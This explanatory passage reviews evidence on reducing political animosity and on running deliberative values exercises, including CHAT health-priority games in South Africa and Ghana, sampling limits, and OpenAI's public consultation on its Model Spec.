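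Corrections had a clearer effect on the belief they addressed. People who learned that few opponents support undemocratic actions became less willing to support such actions by their own party, by 5.8 points. But telling people that the average opponent would not accept a national disaster in order to win an election slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. So did the text about people being tired of polarisation, although it was one of the best treatments for reducing animosity. Across the 25 treatments, the effects on animosity and on support for undemocratic practices had a correlation of only 0.25. An exercise can therefore make people feel warmer towards opponents without making them more willing to treat those opponents fairly.

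### How quickly the effects fade

Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again, from the control group and ten of the treatment groups. Six of the ten treatments still reduced animosity, but on average only 32 per cent of the original effect remained, and 7 per cent of the effect on support for undemocratic practices. This may be why Westwood concluded that corrections don't reduce polarisation, even though Voelkel's team found that some of them worked at first.

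*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average reduction was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to Voelkel's figure. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, three quarters of the effect had gone after a week. The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. According to Dartmouth's article of the same title, the effect was not significantly larger or longer-lasting when 3,500 people received several treatments at once, or when more than 5,000 people received a treatment repeatedly. A second evening of the same exercise may therefore add less than organisers expect, although nobody in these experiments met an opponent.

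The strongest treatment, a video, has also done less well in a new test. It is a beer advertisement in which three pairs of strangers build a bar together, learn that they disagree about subjects such as feminism or climate change, and choose to stay and talk. In their third study, Fetchenhauer and colleagues showed it to about half of 1,002 Americans. It increased liking for opponents by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 in the earlier trial, though the two studies measured liking differently. Viewers were not significantly more likely to trust an opponent with money. The share who left an opponent with nothing fell from 28.5 to 21.9 per cent, which is a worthwhile change. However, the share who did this only to opponents, and not to their own side, did not fall significantly.

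Many people also thought it was right to treat opponents badly. In the game with 494 players, those who gave an opponent nothing most often answered that this was definitely what they should do. Telling them that opponents share their values may not help much if they believe opponents no longer deserve fair treatment.

### When people actually talk

The experiments so far were all online, and participants read, watched or answered something alone. Although the trivia game in Voelkel's study paired people with a partner from the other party, the aim was to score better, not to discuss values. Evidence from real conversations is much thinner. Some Democs players reported more sympathy for opposing views, and most moral graph participants reported more respect for each other, but there was no comparison group in either case.

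*Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* compares people who had talked with a supporter of another party with a control group still waiting for their discussion. Those who had talked reported more sympathy for that party's voters, by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (*d* = 0.43). Their willingness to discuss politics with those voters was also 1.19 points higher, but their comfort with having them as friends was only half a point higher. These immediate effects are roughly as large as those of the best online treatments. The researcher also looked at attitudes two to three weeks later, but warns that this comparison depends on extra assumptions.

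The effect was smaller when the partners disagreed. This matters for values exercises, which bring people together because they disagree. Two people who vote for different parties can have a pleasant conversation about something they agree on, but the residents in the hospital dispute can't avoid the subject they disagree about.

Researchers give conflicting advice about contact between opponents. Some recommend breaking up echo chambers, while others warn against exposing people to the other side. A reader's summary of *What to do about polarization?*, a 2026 systematic review of 89 articles, lists this as one of two unresolved debates in the field. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood favor contact. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that they consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool available, but hard to scale and in need of long-term investment.

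Some of the conflict arises because "polarisation" can mean either the distance between people's positions or their dislike of each other. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, positions moved further apart because one person had cleared up a misunderstanding, which didn't require anyone to like the others less. An exercise should measure distance and dislike separately.

People who discuss an issue only with others who lean the same way often end up with more extreme positions, so a table with five opponents of the closure and one supporter is a poor choice. Mixed groups are safer, but the format can still split people into opposing camps, as the improvised vote in Valsamoggia did. The evidence favours mixed tables, agreed rules and no sudden vote, although no trial has compared all these conditions while measuring hostility.

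### Arguments in the other side's terms

People who have learned what their opponents value may hope to use that knowledge to persuade them. A supporter of the closure could tell someone who ranks tradition first that the town raised money for its hospital to save lives, and that a more practised heart team would honour that purpose. Psychologists call this moral framing. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) tested its effect on attitudes to climate change and on conservation behaviour. As the title suggests, it linked environmental protection to patriotism and similar values that appeal to conservatives.

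Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated that study using a plan they had registered in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. Their title suggests that the technique has limited effects. Both papers studied written messages about the environment, so they don't show what happens when someone hears such an argument from a neighbour who has just listened to them for an hour.

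Moral framing also has a drawback in a group exercise, because people may speak less openly about their values if they expect opponents to use their answers to persuade them. A facilitator can reduce this risk by not allowing attempts at persuasion during the session, or at least not until everyone has finished the second private sort.

### Measuring it in an exercise

Organisers can test both parts of the claim with a few extra questions. Before anyone speaks, each person rates the values and then guesses the other side's average rating. In the example at the start of this section, opponents of the closure rated security 3.55 and supporters rated it 3.00. If the opponents guess that supporters averaged 2.00, they imagine a gap of 1.55 when the real one is 0.55. If they guess 3.00, they have no misperception to correct, and showing them the results is unlikely to change how they feel. Sometimes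 the real gap will be larger than people thought, and organisers should be prepared to report that too.

To measure hostility, organisers can ask each person to rate privately how warmly they feel towards the other side before the session, at the end, and at least two weeks later. The last rating matters most because the online effects faded quickly. Some groups should answer the same questions while they wait for their own session, as in the British study, because feelings in a town can change for reasons unrelated to the exercise.

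One evening with a dozen people can't settle the question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the British discussions, organisers would need about 85 people who had taken part and 85 who were still waiting. For an effect as small as the one in the new test of the beer advertisement, they would need about 800 of each. People at the same table influence one another, which raises these numbers further. It would therefore help if towns running similar exercises used the same questions and combined their results.

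## Whom the result speaks for and what it can justify

Pooling results from several towns gives researchers more people to study, but it doesn't make those people typical of their towns. If each meeting attracts mainly retired people with a free evening, ten meetings produce a larger sample of the same kind of people. Even a typical sample can agree on something unwise or unjust, so organisers need to consider whom a result represents separately from what it justifies.

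### What a dozen people can establish

A meeting of twelve people, like a Q study, can show that a viewpoint exists but not how common it is. If one resident opposes the hospital closure because her mother died on a long ambulance journey, the health authority can ask what would reassure her, but it can't tell from the meeting whether 1 or 40 per cent of the town agrees.

Drawing the twelve at random helps less than people expect, because the group is so small. If six of them rank security first, the share in the whole town could plausibly be from 21 to 79 per cent. If half of a random 1,000 did, the range would be 47 to 53 per cent. A small group can also miss a viewpoint altogether. If 10 per cent of residents hold a view, there is a 28 per cent chance that nobody in a random group of twelve holds it. It takes 29 people to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

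A small, carefully chosen group can still produce useful results. Johnson, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Community‐Driven Research Priorities for Genetic Counseling*, brought together 12 people from four American advisory boards, which represented Hispanic, Black, Hmong and Somali communities. The members of each board first ranked five cards with research ideas from their own earlier meetings. They then formed three groups, each with one person from every board, and each group picked its top idea from a larger set. One group chose to work with primary care clinics so that more people see a genetic counsellor.

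The exercise shows that people from four communities can agree on a research agenda, but not that most Somali Americans share it, especially since many of the 12 had professional degrees and jobs in health.

### Volunteers, quotas and random selection

Volunteers are the easiest participants to find, but they tend to have spare time and strong feelings. In a quota sample, organisers fill places until the group matches the population on known characteristics, such as age and sex. Random selection gives everyone on a list the same chance of an invitation, so organisers can't favour people they know, but the people invited can still say no.

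Suppose the health authority invites 900 residents at random, and a third of them distrust it. If 10 per cent of the distrustful residents accept, and 40 per cent of the others, 270 people will come. Only 30 of them, or 11 per cent, will distrust the authority. Quotas for age and sex won't correct this if distrust is equally common among young and old, men and women. The authority could partly correct this by asking about trust on the reply form and reserving a third of the places for people who distrust it, but those who never reply would still be missing.

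*What works in engaging communities?* (Watson, Barker and colleagues, 2023) compares versions of CHAT about nutrition in Ghana, Burkina Faso and Soweto, a township outside Johannesburg. The table compares their recruitment with that of a CHAT exercise in rural South Africa and an online consultation by the AI company OpenAI.

| Exercise | People | How organisers found them | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
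| Rural South Africa | 63 | Fieldworkers recruited a mix of villages, ages and sexes | People the fieldworkers didn't approach |
| Northern Ghana | 53 | Random draw from a population database | People who declined or couldn't spare three hours |
| Burkina Faso | 93 | Local informants invited people in person | People the informants didn't know or didn't get on with |
| Soweto | 47 | Research assistants approached people at a hospital taxi rank | People who rarely pass through it |
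| OpenAI | About 1,000 | Recruitment in 19 countries | Anyone who can't read English |

### Who stays away

Organisers can help people who want to come but can't by paying them, arranging transport and avoiding bad dates, such as the market day that clashed with a session in Burkina Faso.

Other people reject the exercise itself. They may distrust the sponsor or believe that it has already decided. Someone who considers abortion murder may not want to put "life" in a row of cards beside "independence", as if it were one preference among many. Free transport won't persuade these people to attend. Their absence makes agreement look more common than it is, because the people most willing to sit down with opponents probably have the most in common with them.

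Some people who would otherwise decline may take part if neither side associates the sponsor with the other. Organisers can also let each camp choose its own representatives, as Johnson and colleagues did. One of their boards voted, and others nominated members or asked for volunteers. A report should give the number of people organisers invited, the number who declined and the reasons they gave, and it should not count anyone's absence as consent.

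### Remaking the CHAT board for rural South Africa

An exercise designed in one country may offer people elsewhere the wrong choices. *CHAT SA* describes how a team that was led from the University of the Witwatersrand and included Marion Danis rebuilt the American health insurance game for Bushbuckridge, a poor rural area in the north-east of South Africa. South Africa plans to introduce national health insurance and will have to decide what it covers.

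The researchers listed health priorities from 14 policy documents. They then held separate discussions with 13 home-based carers from the area, seven provincial and local experts, and eight national policy-makers. Each person wrote two important health problems on sticky notes and put them on a blank wheel. The carers represented the community because they live there and look after patients at home. However, the team invited only carers who spoke English.

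The carers were the only group to make malaria, or rape and domestic abuse, a separate priority. The carers and the local experts also talked at length about access to care, including distant clinics, long queues and rude staff. The national policy-makers did not raise access. The board included all of these topics. If the team had asked only national officials, players might have had no way to choose a mobile clinic.

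All three groups mentioned poverty and other social causes of illness, but the team left these out after a provincial expert said, "It is not our competence". Mental health, disability and care for the elderly were also left out, after coming last in a follow-up email ranking that only three local experts and six carers completed. A later result that "the community" gave nothing to mental health would therefore mean little.

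The finished board had seven topics, 25 options and 67 sticker holes, and players got 35 stickers. In a test with 11 residents, medication for diabetes and high blood pressure needed so many stickers that anyone who left it out could choose almost everything else. The team reduced it to 17 stickers, a quarter of the board, although they estimated that it made up about half of the total cost.

This made the game better but the budget less realistic. The 35 stickers represented about R1.04 billion. Medication for these diseases and treatment for HIV and tuberculosis together took 28 stickers, but would have cost R1.34 billion. Malaria treatment took one sticker, worth about R30 million on average, but its estimated cost was under R18,000.

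### What the seven groups chose

In *Deliberative engagement methods on health care priority-setting* (Tugendhaft, Hofman and colleagues, 2021), 63 residents used the board in seven groups. A facilitator from the community led each session. The table shows some of the groups' choices.

| Option | Stickers | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for HIV and tuberculosis | 11 | 6 |
| More mobile clinics | 1 | 6 |
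| Immunisation and food supplements for children | 1 | 6 |
| Medication for diabetes and high blood pressure | 17 | 4 |
| Longer clinic hours | 4 | 4 |
| Treatment for complications, such as strokes | 6 | 3 |
| Long-term medicines at community centres | 2 | 0 |
| Palliative care | 1 | 0 |

Groups often put treatment before prevention because they thought existing health education didn't change anyone's behaviour. The exception was Group 3, which gave up HIV treatment to pay for sex education and wanted to ask the government for more money. Another group first bought diabetes medication, then, after a long debate, moved the stickers to HIV treatment. Several people believed that HIV patients live long lives with treatment, but that diabetes kills people whatever they take.

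It is also useful for officials to know that no group would spend two stickers on supplying long-term medicines through community centres, which was already government policy. Tugendhaft and colleagues suggest that people may fear their neighbours will find out that they have HIV.

Six of the seven groups chose HIV treatment, but each group produced only one plan, as in the Swiss study, so the result doesn't show that 86 per cent of people in the area would choose it. Even if the groups had been chosen at random, the true share of groups that would choose HIV treatment could be as low as 42 per cent.

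People in the same villages also had different priorities. According to *Moving towards social inclusion*, which analyses the private choices, people aged 45 and over typically spent four stickers on the health of mothers and newborns in the last round, while younger people spent two. People with higher household incomes spent more on lifestyle diseases and slightly less on HIV. The paper reports no statistically significant differences between private and group choices, although its table shows one for mothers and newborns. With so few people, the test could easily have missed other differences.

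### The same method in northern Ghana

The Ghanaian exercise in *Engaging community members in setting priorities for nutrition interventions* offers a partial comparison. Selecting all 11 options on its nutrition board would have taken 104 stickers. Men and women met in separate groups, working first in pairs and then all together. All six groups chose wells, farm supplies, training in skills such as dressmaking, iron supplements and fortified food. None chose text messages and posters about nutrition.

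Groups in both countries often preferred direct help to education, but for different reasons. The South Africans doubted that education worked. The Ghanaians said education would be useful once people had enough food and money, and that many of them couldn't read a text message. An analyst who saw only the stickers might report a shared African scepticism about health education, a conclusion neither study supports.

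The Ghanaian figures also contain an unexplained inconsistency. At the published prices, the five options that every group chose cost 80 stickers, but each group had only 60, so the prices, the budget or the recorded choices must be wrong. The reasons people gave are still informative, but we can't tell from the results what they would give up under a fixed budget.

### Language, literacy and speaking in front of others

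Translating a board can mean choosing between a neutral term and one that people understand more easily. The South African team planned to use "non-communicable diseases", but the carers found "lifestyle diseases" easier to understand. The team accepted that term even though it can sound like blame. Value cards carry the same risk, since the most familiar word for a value may already imply approval or disapproval of it.

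In South Africa, two people who knew Shangaan, the local language, checked the written materials. In Ghana, facilitators translated the manual aloud into Kasem or Nankam during the session, so each group may have heard a slightly different description. The researchers consider serious errors unlikely because the facilitators came from the area. In Burkina Faso, the transcripts were translated from the local language into French and then into English. When a result depends on one word, such as "fairness", the report should print the original word beside the translation.

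About a quarter of the Ghanaian participants had no formal education. They could take part because the board had pictures and staff explained each option. This includes people whom a written survey would exclude, but it gives the staff more influence because participants depend on their descriptions of every choice.

People may also hold back in front of someone with authority over them. A young woman who has to return to a clinic next month may not criticise its nurses while one is listening. In South Africa, a group of ten women and one man, all in their twenties, complained that nurses scolded them for wanting contraceptives and then for getting pregnant. The all-male group, with an average age of 55, spent nothing on abuse, and one member said girls lied about rape for money. Putting these two groups together could have challenged the men or silenced the women. Neither study compared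 mixed groups with separate ones, so it is probably safest to let people speak among peers first and then bring their anonymous answers to a joint meeting.

Researchers have authority too. Watson and colleagues found that facilitators decided who could talk and steered discussions towards the research aims. One man in Ghana told them, "We are like blind people and you people came to open our eyes." Someone who feels this way is unlikely to say that the board left out what matters most, so participants' praise for these sessions is weak evidence that the board offered the right options.

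### Time, staff and money

Adapting the South African board took a year, which is too slow for urgent decisions, and each session took half a day. In Burkina Faso, each session took one facilitator and three other researchers a whole day, including transport. The ten sessions therefore took about 40 person-days to hear from 93 people, not counting transcription or translation. CHAT also has a licence fee, which the developers waive for joint projects.

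Johnson and colleagues' meeting took one day but drew on 22 earlier meetings held over two years. They paid the 12 participants $400 each, plus travel, meals and lodging. A town that copies only the final day would save most of the cost but lose the meetings that produced the ideas on the cards.

Organisers who run out of time are likely to drop the last private round. The Ghanaian exercise had no such round, so there is no way to tell whether participants still supported their group's choices when they were on their own. Even so, it took three hours and left people tired. Shortening the explanations is worse than dropping the round, because people then choose between options they don't understand.

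Moving online makes it much cheaper to reach a thousand people, but it excludes those without a suitable device, which is a serious problem in rural areas. People answering alone also lose the chance to hear why a neighbour needs something. One advantage of a digital board, as Tugendhaft and colleagues point out, is that it could change prices as people choose. Leaving out diabetes medication would then make treating complications more expensive, as it would in reality.

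### Does agreement give anyone a reason to act?

That people agree is a fact about them. If every resident ranks security first, it doesn't follow that security matters most.

There are still good reasons to give agreement some weight. The people who have to live with a decision, and pay for it, have a claim to influence it. They also know things that officials don't, as the carers did about queues and distant clinics. And a public body has to rely on somebody's values. Data can show how many years of life a drug adds per rand, but not whether those years matter more than relief from pain. If officials don't ask the public, they will use their own values or those of whoever lobbies them.

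The South African sessions also show why agreement isn't enough to justify a policy. In two groups, people strongly endorsed the claim that young women wouldn't be raped if they dressed properly. Their agreement gives the government no reason to teach this in schools. Some groups chose where to put their stickers partly because they believed that diabetes kills people despite treatment, and a priority based on a factual mistake loses its justification once someone corrects the mistake. Palliative care needed only one sticker and got none, but people who are dying rarely attend half-day workshops, and those who did attend can give up only their own claim to such care.

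Tugendhaft and colleagues conclude that officials should read the results alongside human rights, ethical principles and evidence on cost-effectiveness. Officials could then cite ethics to reject whichever public values they dislike. Sponsors can reduce this risk by stating in advance which rights are not up for a vote and by having someone correct factual errors during the session. Within those limits, a value that opponents share should count as a strong reason, and a sponsor that acts against it should have to explain why in public.

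Even then, the reason may support several policies. Both sides of the dispute already appeal to security, so a shared concern for it would not give the health authority a clear duty. An overlapping consensus on publishing evidence before any closure would give it one.

### Who made the final decision

Participants in the CHAT exercises in Africa did not control any real money. The South African facilitator told them that the researchers would "try and feedback these views to the government who decides which services to provide". This was honest, but Tugendhaft and colleagues describe only the potential to inform policy and report no decision that changed as a result. South African law provides for community health committees to help set priorities for local clinics, but the researchers say this doesn't happen in practice.

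Watson and colleagues worry that a single session raises hopes and then looks like a box-ticking exercise. They suggest involving policy-makers in the game or taking the results to them, and point to groups elsewhere that meet monthly for several years. An evaluation should also interview the sponsor, since participants rarely know what happened to their answers. *Evaluation of a deliberative approach to citizen involvement*, for example, reports interviews with both the health commissioner's staff and members of the public, held after four events with 139 citizens about English health spending.

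OpenAI both ran its consultation and had the power to act on it. The company's Model Spec sets out how its AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies in February, and a fuller exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking.

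A language model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, which participants did not have to read, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score 50 per cent if OpenAI counted pairs of responses. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the document.

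Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported proposals to allow erotica and political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI did not adopt them. It was cautious partly because of the risk of mass manipulation, which someone judging one response at a time had no reason to consider.

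Collective Constitutional AI gave its participants more influence than OpenAI gave its own, because the researchers trained a model directly on the rules the public had endorsed. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, without asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. It acknowledged this, along with the small sample and doubts about the legitimacy of such an automated process, and released the data so that others could check its interpretation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback, but it does not appear to have run a second consultation on this scale.

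Critics say consultation can lend authority to a decision somebody has already made. The minister in the Democs scenario did this when he took silence on an obscure website as approval. A health authority could do it more subtly by signing the contract for the larger hospital, then asking residents about their values and quoting the word "security" in its press release. OpenAI is a harder case because its consultation did change the document, but 80 per cent agreement is also convenient for a company that wants its existing rules to look popular.

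A sponsor can answer the charge by announcing, before anyone sorts a card, which parts of the decision are still open and what result would change its mind. If the closure is already final, it can say so and ask only about transport and night care. Afterwards, it should publish what it adopted and rejected, with reasons, and ask participants whether it understood them.
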